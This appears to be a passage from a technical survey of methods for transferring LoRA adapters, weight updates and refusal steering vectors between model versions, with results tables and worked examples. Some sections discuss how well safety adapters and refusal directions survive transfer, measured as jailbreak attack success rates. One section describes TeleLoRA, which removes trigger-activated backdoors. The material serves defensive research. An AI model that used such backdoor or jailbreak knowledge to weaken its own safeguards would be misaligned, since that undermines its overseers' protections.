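Copying did worse in a later test in *ReLoRA*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news. After each stage, they attached an adapter they had trained on the original model for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The adapter always worked less well than on the original model, though better than no adapter. Among the updated models, it worked best on the one from the fourth stage, despite the additional training, perhaps because news resembles Llama's original training text.

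Each stage contained only 48,000 passages, a tiny amount next to the training behind a real release. *Heirloom* tested a real one. Its researchers trained personal adapters on Qwen3-4B for 19 people who label films with one of 15 tags, and then copied the adapters to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba made by training the same model further. The two versions have the same layers, matrix shapes and vocabulary, so every adapter loaded. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. Adapters retrained on the new version scored 58.3%, and a general film-tagging adapter with no personal data scored 44.5%. Copying therefore kept about half of what personal training was worth on the new model:

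(51.6 − 44.5) / (58.3 − 44.5) = 0.51

*Heirloom* attributes the loss to changes in the weights and in how the model encodes word positions, which altered the activations the adapters were trained on.

Full weight updates on OLMo 2 lost their value as the checkpoints moved further apart, and the distance between models' weights seems to matter for adapters too. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies a small adapter that helps a model follow chains of lookups, in which each line of a text depends on an earlier line. When the adapter was copied unchanged from a pretrained model to its post-trained descendants, it kept its effect on those whose weights had moved little but could lose much of it on those whose weights had moved further. The paper cautions that the models may also differ in how well they handle the fixed answer format.

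The same experiments suggest that adapters also become less effective on updated models because the layers where an adapter is useful can change during pretraining, while a copied adapter stays in its original layer. After OLMo-3-7B had seen about 336 billion tokens, a new adapter in layer 12 let the model follow chains of 8.2 lines, and one in layer 6 let it follow 23.7. In the finished model, an adapter in layer 12 reached 21.5 lines.

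### Multiple choice and generated text

Most of these results come from tasks in which the model only picks a label or an option, which probably makes copying look better than it is. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, a re-evaluation presented at ICML 2026, moved adapters between related base models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions and on translation. The adapters kept their skill at multiple choice fairly easily, but their translation got substantially worse.

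One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a long answer. In a multiple-choice test, the adapter can lose much of its effect without changing the score, as long as the right option still ranks first. A translation depends on the choice of every token. Suppose a 100-token answer is acceptable only if every token is good, and the chance of a good token falls from 99.5% to 98.5%. The share of acceptable answers then falls from 61% to 22%. Real translations tolerate some errors, so the actual loss would be smaller.

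The re-evaluation also compared copying with two more elaborate methods, Cross-LoRA and ProLoRA, which try to align the old model with the new one before moving the adapter. Plain copying consistently did better. This makes sense because two versions from the same lineage already share most of their coordinates, so an alignment step has little to correct and can introduce errors of its own. The result is weaker evidence about models from separate training runs, where there is more to align. Even between related models, success depended on how similar the base weights were.

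A conversion method therefore has to beat two baselines, plain copying and retraining. All three methods would have looked useful in a comparison with the unpatched model.

### Adjusting an old adapter

Copying adds the old adapter at full strength, which may no longer be the right amount. Xu and colleagues look for a better starting point by combining the adapter with the base model's own change:

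start = αD + βΔ

D is the difference between the new and old base models, compressed into the form of a LoRA adapter, and Δ is the old task adapter. Simple addition corresponds to α = β = 1. They tested other values after training Llama-3.1-8B on OpenOrca:

| Task | Simple addition | Best combination found | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting posts into 20 newsgroups | 35.6% | 77.2% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
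| MMLU | 52.4% | 73.4% | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Simple addition scored lower on MMLU than the 66.8% that Lin and colleagues measured for the same Llama without any adapter, although their test settings were different. Surprisingly, OpenOrca training did little harm to copied adapters in PortLLM but a lot here. The base models, tasks and training procedures all differed, so it's hard to tell which caused the contrast, but it is a good reason not to rely on either result for a new pair of models.

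In both rows, the best combination nearly doubles the old adapter's strength. The extra strength does no harm when sorting newsgroup posts, but running a safety adapter at 1.9 times its original strength might make the model refuse many more harmless requests. A search that measured only attack success would not detect this.

ReLoRA finds α and β by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. It then trains the adapter further, at first with a strong penalty that keeps the adapter near its starting point. This raises accuracy quickly. Later it weakens the penalty so the adapter can fit the new model better. Xu and colleagues report that ReLoRA reached the required accuracy up to 8.9 times faster than competing methods, and that its final accuracy was up to 4.6 points higher. These are the best cases from tests on six tasks, three model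 families and three kinds of update.

The saving matters most to a company with many adapters. Retraining 2,000 adapters at about four GPU-hours each takes about 8,000 GPU-hours. An operator with a single safety adapter would save a few hours at most and would still need data for the search and the extra training.

All of this requires the old adapter to fit the new model's matrices. LoRASuite, a 2025 method for upgrades that change the architecture, matches up parts of the old and new models, maps the adapter's weights from one to the other, and fine-tunes the result on a small amount of task data. *Heirloom* tested it on the upgrade from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, again with film tags. The mapped adapter scored 8.9%, not far above the 6.7% expected from random guessing among 15 tags, while the new model without any adapter scored 26.3%. Fine-tuning the mapped adapter on up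 to 100 labelled examples raised its score only to 26.2%, and the same fine-tuning worked better when it started from a completely new adapter.

This result may understate how well LoRASuite works. Its published code doesn't support this pair of models, so the researchers wrote their own version from the paper's equations, and the mapping produced unusually large weight changes. The two Phi models have the same number of layers and the same width, and some of their matrices have matching shapes, so the researchers also tried copying only the parts of the adapter that fit. This simpler method raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

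### Training a new adapter on the old model's answers

Heirloom transfers the old adapter's behavior instead of its weights. During an upgrade, the phone first runs the old model with the user's adapter on a set of film descriptions and records the probability of each tag. It then deletes the old model from memory, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. This doesn't require the user's original tags or enough memory to hold both models at once.

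Comparing probabilities for whole tags also avoids a problem with vocabularies. Qwen3 splits text into tokens from a list of about 152,000, and Qwen3.5 uses a different list of about 248,000, so the two models' predictions for the next token can't be compared one by one. But every tag starts with some token in each list. For a film x and a tag t, Heirloom takes the old model's score z for the first token of t and computes

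p(t) = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all 15 tags)

It does the same for the new model and trains the adapter to reduce the difference between the two sets of 15 probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the old model gives a film 60% for "dark comedy" and 30% for "violence", the new adapter learns both numbers. Training on the full probabilities gave accuracies 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than training on the most probable tag alone.

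The researchers tested three upgrades to a new generation, in addition to the Qwen3-4B refresh. The move to Qwen3.5 changes much more than the vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with ordinary attention, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, of which 18 use a different kind of attention with different matrices. The old adapter has nothing to attach to in those layers. Film-tagging accuracy was:

| Change of base model | Old model, old adapter | New model, general adapter | New model, old adapter copied | New model, Heirloom | New model, retrained with the user's tags |
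|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | Does not fit | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | Does not fit | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | Fits only in part | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9% | 44.5% | 51.6% | 58.1% | 58.3% |

Heirloom scored within two points of retraining in every row. The largest phone upgrade that the researchers timed, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

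Much of the benefit comes from what the old adapter had learned, rather than from extra practice at tagging films. When the researchers instead used the old base model with the general adapter as the teacher, on the same film descriptions, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15 points below that of the old personal model.

The choice of prompts has a smaller effect on accuracy. The results in the table use descriptions of films that the user had already tagged, and the old model largely reproduces the user's choices on these. With 512 public descriptions instead, accuracy on the three new generations was 0.5 to 1.9 points below that of the old personal model, and with descriptions that the new model wrote, it was 1.3 to 2.2 points below. *Heirloom* also cites *UpgradeBench* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which studied upgrades across successive Qwen generations and found that relabelling stored inputs can come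 close to retraining with correct labels.

Heirloom did less well at writing text. To write headlines in a journalist's style, the new adapter learns from headlines that the old model writes. Scores measure overlap with the journalist's actual headlines, from 0 to 100. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B, the old personal model scored 13.4, Heirloom scored 13.6, and retraining on the real headlines scored 14.6. On the smaller Qwen upgrade, Heirloom scored 12.3, slightly below the old model's 12.7, while retraining scored 13.1. A new adapter that imitates the old one is unlikely to become much better than it, even when the new base model is more capable.

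The old adapter was also a poor starting point for training. On the Qwen3-4B refresh, starting from the copied personal adapter instead of the new general one lowered the result by 1 point for retraining and 5.1 points for Heirloom. In ReLoRA and the OLMo 2 experiments, by contrast, old updates sped up later training. One difference is that Heirloom had a good alternative, a general adapter already trained for the new model. Another is that ReLoRA adjusts the old adapter's strength before training starts.

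### Negative flips

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and is wrong after it, and the rate is

negative flip rate = (answers right before and wrong after) / (answers right before)

*MUSCLE* (2024) applied this measure to language model updates. It trained a separate adapter for each task on both the old and new models, so any flips did not come from copying over the old adapter. Retraining an adapter restores average performance but does not guarantee performance on individual prompts.

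The *Heirloom* results show how large the hidden changes can be. The numbers below are approximate and follow from the published averages:

| Change and method | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Newly wrong, per 100 films | Newly right, per 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B refresh, old adapter copied | 58.9% → 51.6% | 23% | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B refresh, retrained | 58.9% → 58.3% | 17% | 10 | 9 |
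| Qwen3-4B refresh, Heirloom | 58.9% → 58.1% | 13% | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B, retrained | 54.3% → 56.7% | 21% | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B, Heirloom | 54.3% → 56.2% | 14% | 8 | 10 |

In the second row, accuracy barely moved, but the answers for about one film in five switched between right and wrong. In the fourth row, the average improved, but the new model got wrong about a fifth of what the old one had got right. Heirloom trains the new adapter to agree with the old model, so it caused fewer negative flips than retraining in both cases, but it also corrected fewer of the old model's mistakes.

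Some answers would have flipped even without a new base model. When the researchers ran the same retraining twice on the same data, the two adapters' accuracies differed by 2.4 to 3 points on average. Training two adapters on the old model with different random seeds and counting the flips between them would show how many flips to expect without an upgrade.

Whole models show the same pattern between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen question by question, sampling several answers to each. The overall gain in accuracy was the net result of larger gains and losses on individual questions. The new versions tended to do better on questions the old ones had usually got wrong, and worse on questions the old ones had usually got right. Llama became less accurate in physics and Qwen in law. Checking a single answer per question missed 42% of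 the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

For safety, the flips that matter are harmful requests that the old model refused and the new one answers. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before an update. If the updated model answers four malware requests that the old one refused, and refuses four fraud requests that the old one answered, the attack success rate (ASR) is still 5%. A company that had approved the old model for a programming tool would want to know about the four malware requests. Cacioli's results and the differences Fraser and colleagues found between repeated runs both suggest asking each question several times.

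### Inferences for safety adapters

A safety adapter, like a film-tagging adapter, is a product BA fitted to the inputs of particular layers. If a new release changes those inputs, BA will respond differently, whatever the adapter's purpose. This suggests that a safety adapter can load on a new version without an error and still lose part of its effect, and that the risk grows the more the two versions' weights differ.

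The recovery fractions are much less informative. A loss that hardly matters for a task can matter a great deal for safety. If a safety adapter lowers the ASR from 40% to 5% on the model it was made for, and a copy recovers 0.9 of that gain on a similar new version, the ASR there is

40 − 0.9 × (40 − 5) = 8.5%

The model now gives 70% more harmful answers than before, even though the same recovery fraction would be excellent for sentiment analysis. An average over fixed prompts also understates the problem, because attackers look for the prompts on which a model fails.

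It is also unclear whether safety adapters would lose value at the same rate as task adapters. Refusing is a simpler behaviour than translating and depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, so it might hold up as well as multiple choice does. New chat models can also usually refuse some requests without an adapter, but they have not learned how a particular person tags films. A degraded safety adapter might therefore do little harm, or it might make an already cautious model refuse harmless requests. Finding out which happens for a given model requires measuring ASR and over-refusal on the new version, with and without the old adapter.

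Heirloom's approach could in principle be used for safety. An operator would run the old protected model on harmful and harmless prompts, record its answers, and train a new adapter to reproduce them. This would work across architecture changes and would probably cause fewer negative flips than starting again. But the new adapter would also learn the old model's failures, including its answers to any jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, and it would learn little about kinds of attack the prompts didn't cover.

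The main reasons for avoiding retraining are also weaker for safety adapters. Heirloom was designed for phones that may no longer have the user's private labels, and ReLoRA for companies that may have thousands of adapters. A safety adapter typically has one developer, who can keep the training data and needs only one new adapter per release. If an operator still has the data, copying the old adapter is mostly useful as a stopgap while the new one trains, and as a baseline for judging whether retraining was worth it.

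## Moving weight updates between separately trained models

Models from separate pretraining runs usually don't share coordinates, so a copied update can change the wrong neurons, as in the swapped-neuron example. Several methods therefore translate the update before adding it.

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on CLIP, a type of image model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. A CLIP model can attempt a new task without fine-tuning, though often badly, so its score before fine-tuning is the baseline for measuring a translated update.

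### TransFusion: reordering heads and neurons

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransFusion. The method searches for a way to reorder the old model's neurons so that the old model's weights resemble the new model's, then applies the same reordering to the update. It needs only the weights of both models, but their shapes must match.

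Transformers are harder to reorder than simpler networks because attention runs through several parallel units called heads, and each head has its own rows in the query, key and value matrices. A method that treats all the rows as one list can move rows between heads, and the reordered model then computes something different. TransFusion avoids this in three steps:

1. It pairs each head in the old model with one in the new model by comparing their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These don't depend on the order of the rows. A head with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and so does a head with those rows swapped.
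2. Within each pair of heads, it reorders the rows to make the two sets of weights as similar as possible. It reorders the MLP neurons in a similar way.
3. It corrects the residual connections. A layer adds its output to its input, so if the two follow different orders, the sum combines unrelated numbers. TransFusion reorders the input to match.

The new model's weights θ_B then receive the reordered update π(τ) at strength α:

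θ_new = θ_B + απ(τ)

An operator has to find the reordering only once for each pair of models and can then reuse it for any number of updates. Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates between two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The last two columns are changes in percentage points:

| Task | New model alone | Old update added directly | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
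| Satellite images | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |

TransFusion turned losses into small gains. Fine-tuning had brought the old model well above 95% on every task except textures, so the translated updates recovered at most about a tenth of the possible gain. On four language tasks with two possible answers each, gains ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points, but the models were CLIP's text encoders, which started at 41% to 55%.

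No reordering can match a feature that one model stores in a single neuron and another spreads over ten.

### GradFix: filtering the update by the gradient

GradFix, the method in the gradient-sign masking paper by Rinaldi and colleagues, leaves the update's entries where they are and discards those that seem likely to harm the new model. It also needs matching shapes. The operator runs a few labelled examples through the new model and computes the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss (the model's error on the task) rises as each weight increases. GradFix keeps an entry of the update τ only if it moves its weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

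keep τ_i if sign(τ_i) = sign(−g_i)

For a small change δ in the weights, the new loss is approximately

L(θ_B + δ) ≈ L(θ_B) + (sum of g_i × δ_i)

GradFix keeps only entries whose sign is opposite to their gradient's, so every term in the sum is negative or zero. For example, if the update is (2, −1, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4, −0.2), the products are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.1. Adding the whole update at a small strength α therefore raises the loss by about 0.1α. GradFix discards the first entry, and adding the remaining two lowers the loss by about 0.5α.

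This guarantee holds only for small steps, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. In a later test by the same research group, the model scored about 60% without any update, 54.5% with GradFix at full strength, and 36.1% at double strength. The operator therefore needs labelled data both to compute the gradient and to choose the strength.

With few examples the gradient is noisy, so GradFix finds the gradient's sign for each weight on each example and uses the majority sign. On five image tasks, with one labelled example per class, GradFix raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5%, about a quarter of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 94.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples reached 59.9%. With five examples per class, GradFix reached 67.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 65.0%, so its advantage shrank as data increased.

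It is less clear how much the old update contributes. The guarantee would also hold for a random vector filtered in the same way. When Rinaldi and colleagues kept the size of every entry in the old update but took all the signs from the new model's gradient, the result scored 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix. Random signs gave no benefit. Much of the useful direction therefore seems to come from the new model, with the old update supplying the sizes of the changes. Filtering a random vector with the real gradient signs would be a useful control, because the comparison with few-shot fine-tuning doesn't isolate what the old update adds.

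GradFix also raised average accuracy on five language tasks from 43.5% to 58.5% when moving updates between two Google language models, from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5. However, Google made FLAN-T5 by further training T5 models of this kind, so the two probably share a lineage.

### THESEUS: matching the effect on activations

A wider model has more numbers in each activation, so neither reordering nor filtering can make an update from a narrower model fit. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2026) introduced THESEUS for this case. THESEUS treats two updates as equivalent if they have the same effect on activations, even when their weights are very different.

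The operator runs the same inputs through both original models and records the activations entering and leaving each layer. For a layer's inputs, call these H_A in the old model and H_B in the new one. THESEUS looks for a matrix T that converts one set into the other:

minimize ‖H_A T − H_B‖², subject to TTᵀ = I

The condition makes T a rotation, or a rotation into a larger space if the new model is wider, so it preserves lengths and angles. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution that requires no training. Singular value decomposition splits H_AᵀH_B into UΣVᵀ, and the answer is T = UVᵀ. THESEUS finds one such matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, and the translated update is

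τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

This converts an input in the new model to the old model's coordinates, applies the old update, and converts the result back. Suppose the old model's first and second features correspond to the new model's second and third. If the update made the first input feature raise the second output feature by 0.5 in the old model, it makes the second raise the third by 0.5 in the new one. Real features rarely correspond one to one, but a rotation can also match mixtures of them.

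Restricting the solution to rotations matters when inputs are few. With 64 images, THESEUS scored 66.6%, while an unrestricted solution scored 52.3%, below the 58.8% of the new model alone. So few images leave many directions in the activations unmeasured, and an unrestricted solution can enlarge the update enormously in those directions.

In the main test, Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates for eight image tasks to a wider CLIP model with different pretraining data. With 1,600 images, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Full fine-tuning reached 90.4%, so the recovery fraction was 0.34. Translating a random update through the same matrices raised accuracy by less than half a point, which shows that the gain depends on what the old model learned. GradFix lacks this kind of control.

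THESEUS also did well between models of the same shape. With one example per class, it gained 11.1 of a possible 32.0 points, compared with 10.8 for GradFix and 1.1 for TransFusion. It was much less sensitive to strength than GradFix, scoring between 71% and 73% at strengths from 1 to 2.

Transferring updates between models of different depths is harder because their layers don't correspond. To transfer an update from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, the researchers expanded the smaller model by inserting a new layer after each old one, made by averaging its neighbours' weights. The expanded model's accuracy fell to 8.5%, but the update computed from it still raised the 24-layer model's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%.

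On language tasks, the translated updates helped less when the new model had more data. Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on the model's frozen activations. The translated update raised average accuracy by 22 points with 20 batches of examples, but by only 3.9 points with 100 batches. In the one test where the model wrote text, the score for news summaries rose from 0.105 to 0.144, compared with 0.282 for fine-tuning. That test moved the update between FLAN-T5 and T5 v1.1, which are probably related.

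### Aligning gradients as well

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, improved on THESEUS by considering how fine-tuning produces an update. In basic gradient descent, each step changes a weight matrix by

−η gᵀx

where x is the layer's input as a row of numbers, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. A task vector is the sum of many such products. Their method, BiCo, therefore aligns the inputs by their activations, as THESEUS does, but aligns the outputs by their gradients. It needs labelled examples and a gradient computation in both models, but no training.

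On the same kind of move to a wider CLIP model, BiCo raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5% with 100 images, recovering 0.54 of the possible gain. In the move to a deeper and wider model, the eight task scores average 73.0% before and 83.2% after. (The paper lists the first average as 70.3%, which doesn't match its own task scores.)

Son and colleagues measured a gain of only 3.8 points for THESEUS with 100 images, although its developers had reported 5.8 points with 32. One likely reason is that the strength was not tuned for each task in BiCo's tests, whereas THESEUS's developers chose the best strength using labelled validation data. The size of BiCo's advantage is therefore uncertain. But using gradients to align only the outputs did about as well as THESEUS, which supports the idea that gradients carry information that activations lack.

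### PorTAL: a shared task and a new alignment

Geist (2026), in *PorTAL*, a report from the research group Ramp Labs, does not translate a finished update. PorTAL learns each task in a form that several models can share, and then generates a LoRA adapter for each model. It has three parts:

- a task code, which is a list of 256 numbers for each task
- a shared network, which turns a task code into two small LoRA matrices, Â and B̂, of a standard width
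- a thin alignment for each model, which converts those matrices to the model's own dimensions

The conversion is a pair of matrix products, A = ÂP_in and B = P_outB̂, and the alignment also includes a learned code for each layer. Geist trained all three parts on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using 14 multiple-choice tasks. For each new model, Geist froze the task codes and the shared network and trained only a new alignment, on up to 2,000 labelled examples per task. The average scores were:

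| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Cross-LoRA | 68.5% | Not reported |
| PorTAL's design, trained from scratch on the new model | 78.5% | Not reported |
| PorTAL | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| Separate LoRA adapter for each task | 79.5% | 77.8% |

PorTAL's recovery fractions are 0.98 on Qwen3-8B and 0.94 on Gemma, which belongs to a different family. Cross-LoRA recovered only 0.14 on Qwen3-8B.

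*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports much better results. The method aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices and projects the old adapter onto them, without any data or training. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the paper reports an average relative gain of 0.85% from transferred adapters and 0.98% from adapters trained on the new model. Because even the trained adapters gained less than 1%, these tests can hardly distinguish a working adapter from a useless one.

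Ramp Labs makes the same point about retention, a common measure equal to the transferred adapter's accuracy divided by the trained adapter's. Cross-LoRA's retention on Qwen3-8B is 86% (68.5/79.5), but the model without any adapter would score 84%.

### How much of PorTAL's gain is transfer

The comparison with Cross-LoRA is unfair because PorTAL trains on thousands of labelled examples in the new model, while Cross-LoRA trains on none. A fairer baseline is PorTAL's design trained from scratch on Qwen3-8B, which recovered 0.92 of the gain. With that much data, the frozen parts from the smaller models added at most 0.7 points, so training on the new model alone could achieve nearly all of the gain.

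Transfer may matter more when data is scarce. On Qwen3-8B, PorTAL needed about 500 examples per task to reach 77%, while separate LoRA adapters needed about 1,000. This roughly halves the data an operator needs, but part of the reduction could come from training one alignment on all 14 tasks together, while each LoRA adapter learned from only one. The comparison didn't include the from-scratch version at smaller data sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from transfer.

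Old parts can also appear to help when their content is irrelevant. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 user-made adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Merging them with coefficients fitted to a new task improved performance, but adapters filled with random numbers gave similar results. Replacing PorTAL's frozen parts with random ones would be a good test of how much they contribute.

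An even better test would be to fit the alignment on 13 tasks and then generate an adapter for the fourteenth, without showing the new model any examples of that task. Any gain on it would have to come from the old models. A safety version of this test would fit the alignment on ordinary tasks and then generate an adapter for refusals.

PorTAL also worked less well on some tasks, recovering only 42% of the gain on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and 57% to 61% on two tests of common sense. Every task was multiple choice, which is an easier test of transfer than generating text. Ramp's *PorTAL refit for Mistral 7B v0.3* extends the method to a third developer's model but uses the same 14 tasks.

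### What each method needs

The recovery fractions below are the highest from the comparisons above or from the same papers' tests with more examples. The first four rows come from image classification and the last two from multiple-choice questions, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Data from the task | Gradients | Matching shapes? | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | None | None | Yes | About 0.1 |
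| GradFix | A few labelled examples per class | New model | Yes | 0.42 |
| THESEUS | Unlabelled inputs, plus labels if tuning the strength | None | No | 0.47 (same shape), 0.34 (wider) |
| BiCo | A few labelled examples per class | Both models | No | 0.58 (same shape), 0.54 (wider) |
| Cross-LoRA | None in the original method | None | No | 0.14 |
| PorTAL | Up to 2,000 labelled examples per task | Full training of the alignment | No | 0.94 to 0.98 |

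Methods that use more information from the new model generally recover more of the gain. The two that can work from the weights alone recover little. The one whose results come close to those of ordinary fine-tuning is a form of fine-tuning.

### Tests with a safety update

No published test appears to show any of these six methods moving refusals between separately trained models. The closest experiment concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with a particular phrase. *TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on eight language models to take a model's activations and generate a LoRA adapter that removes that model's backdoor. Reordering the neurons in a layer reorders the adapter's entries to match, so the network does not depend on any one model's neuron order.

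The test used 21 models that the network had not trained on, with undisclosed architectures and triggers. TeleLoRA left an attack success rate (ASR) of 59%, which its developers describe as the best result, and lowered general knowledge scores somewhat. That ASR is hard to reconcile with the paper's combined score of 0.51, which multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the share of general knowledge that the model kept. Even if every attack had succeeded beforehand, a fall to 59% would be a reduction of only 41%, so the score should be lower unless general knowledge improved. A second experiment, on jailbreaks, measured how well models predicted safe answers rather than whether the attacks succeeded. TeleLoRA also generates a new adapter for each model, so the method is portable but the individual adapters are not.

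If a safety update transferred only as well as the image updates did, much of the risk would remain. Suppose a purpose-built module lowers the ASR from 40% to 5%. A transferred update with a recovery fraction of 0.34 would lower it only to 28%, and even BiCo's 0.54 would lower it only to 21%.

Both methods would also need carefully chosen examples. THESEUS can align only the directions in which its sample activations vary, so a sample of ordinary text might miss the differences between harmful and harmless prompts that refusal depends on. GradFix would need harmful requests paired with refusals, and its guarantee would cover only the loss on those examples, so it could make the model refuse harmless requests too. An operator who has such examples and can compute gradients could train a new safety module instead.

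## Steering vectors across model sizes and families

A steering vector depends on the coordinates of the model it came from as much as a weight update does. But it has only a few thousand numbers, so it should be easier to move than a weight update, which methods like THESEUS have to translate matrix by matrix. An operator who wants to reuse a steering vector in a model of another size or family can copy it unchanged, if the widths match, or convert it with a map between the two models' activations.

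### Copying a vector unchanged

Abu Shairah and colleagues found one pair of chat models with residual streams of the same width, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a refusal direction in each model and used ROSI, their rank-one edit, to build either direction into either model. The two models' layers don't need to correspond, because ROSI writes the same direction into every layer. The attack success rates (ASRs) on four sets of harmful prompts were:

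| Model | Refusal direction | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest (adversarial) | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 32.3% | 7.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Its own | 5.0% | 1.6% | 11.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | From the 32B model | 5.0% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 42.0% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Its own | 21.7% | 12.2% | 19.9% | 72.6% |
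| Qwen2.5-32B | From the 14B model | 28.7% | 12.5% | 22.9% | 76.9% |

Both models became safer when steered with the other's direction. The 14B model did at least as well with the 32B model's direction as with its own, with a recovery fraction of 1.25 on WildJailbreak. The 32B model gained less from the 14B model's direction than from its own, with recovery fractions between 0.60 and 0.95. General ability hardly changed. The largest loss was 2.1 points, for the 14B model on yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 2.2 points when it used its own direction.

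Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. Some of the difference could also be noise in extracting the direction. On Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate after the edit varied between 96.6% and 99.5% as they changed the number of prompt pairs from 10 to 100. Variation of that size could account for the 0.7-point difference on HarmBench, but probably not the 9.4-point difference on WildJailbreak.

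It is harder to explain why copying worked at all. If Alibaba trained the two models separately, a direction from one should be almost arbitrary in the other. The two models may share some training history, or ROSI's edit may raise refusals with many different directions. Testing a random direction of the same length would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this control for the swap. It also doesn't give the cosine between the two directions or say how often the swapped models refused harmless requests.

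Copying failed in the other published test on models of equal width, evidently because the two models don't share a set of coordinates, even though they have the same developer and family name. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) copied vectors for seven concepts between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then measured the probability the model gave to the answer matching the concept in two-choice questions. Of the 14 copied vectors, 10 lowered this probability, and most results ended near 50%, which is chance level. The copied refusal vectors lowered the probability of the refusing answer from 74% to 45% in Llama 2 and from 77% to 49% in Llama 3.1.

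### Fitting a map between activations

When copying fails, an operator can look for a rule that converts one model's activations into the other's. An affine map is a simple rule of this kind. It multiplies the old model's activation h by a matrix A and adds a constant vector p, called the offset:

h_new ≈ Ah_old + p

To find A and p, a researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the activations, and chooses the values that make the error as small as possible. Suppose each model has only two coordinates and three texts give these activations:

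| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless request | (1, 1) | (11, 3) |
| A harmful request | (4, 1) | (11, 9) |
| Another harmless request | (1, 3) | (13, 3) |

From the first text to the second, the old model's first coordinate rises by 3 and the new model's second coordinate rises by 6. From the first text to the third, the old model's second coordinate and the new model's first coordinate both rise by 2. The map is therefore (x, y) → (y + 10, 2x + 1), with linear part A(x, y) = (y, 2x) and offset p = (10, 1).

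The first two texts give a refusal direction of (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0) in the old model. Applying A alone to this direction gives (0, 6), which equals the difference between the new model's activations, (11, 9) − (11, 3). Copying (3, 0) unchanged would shift the new model's activations along the wrong coordinate.

The offset should not be added to a vector like this one. A refusal direction is the difference between two averages, and the offset is in both of them, so it cancels:

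(Aμ_harmful + p) − (Aμ_harmless + p) = A(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Adding it anyway would give (0, 6) + (10, 1) = (10, 7) in the example. Scaled to length one, this is about (0.82, 0.57) instead of (0, 1), so most of the push would be along a coordinate unrelated to refusal.

### From a smaller Gemma to a larger one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that affine maps work because models trained on similar data learn the same underlying features. In their account, each model's activations are a different projection of a larger shared space, so a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. They state this hypothesis only for models with the same training data and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

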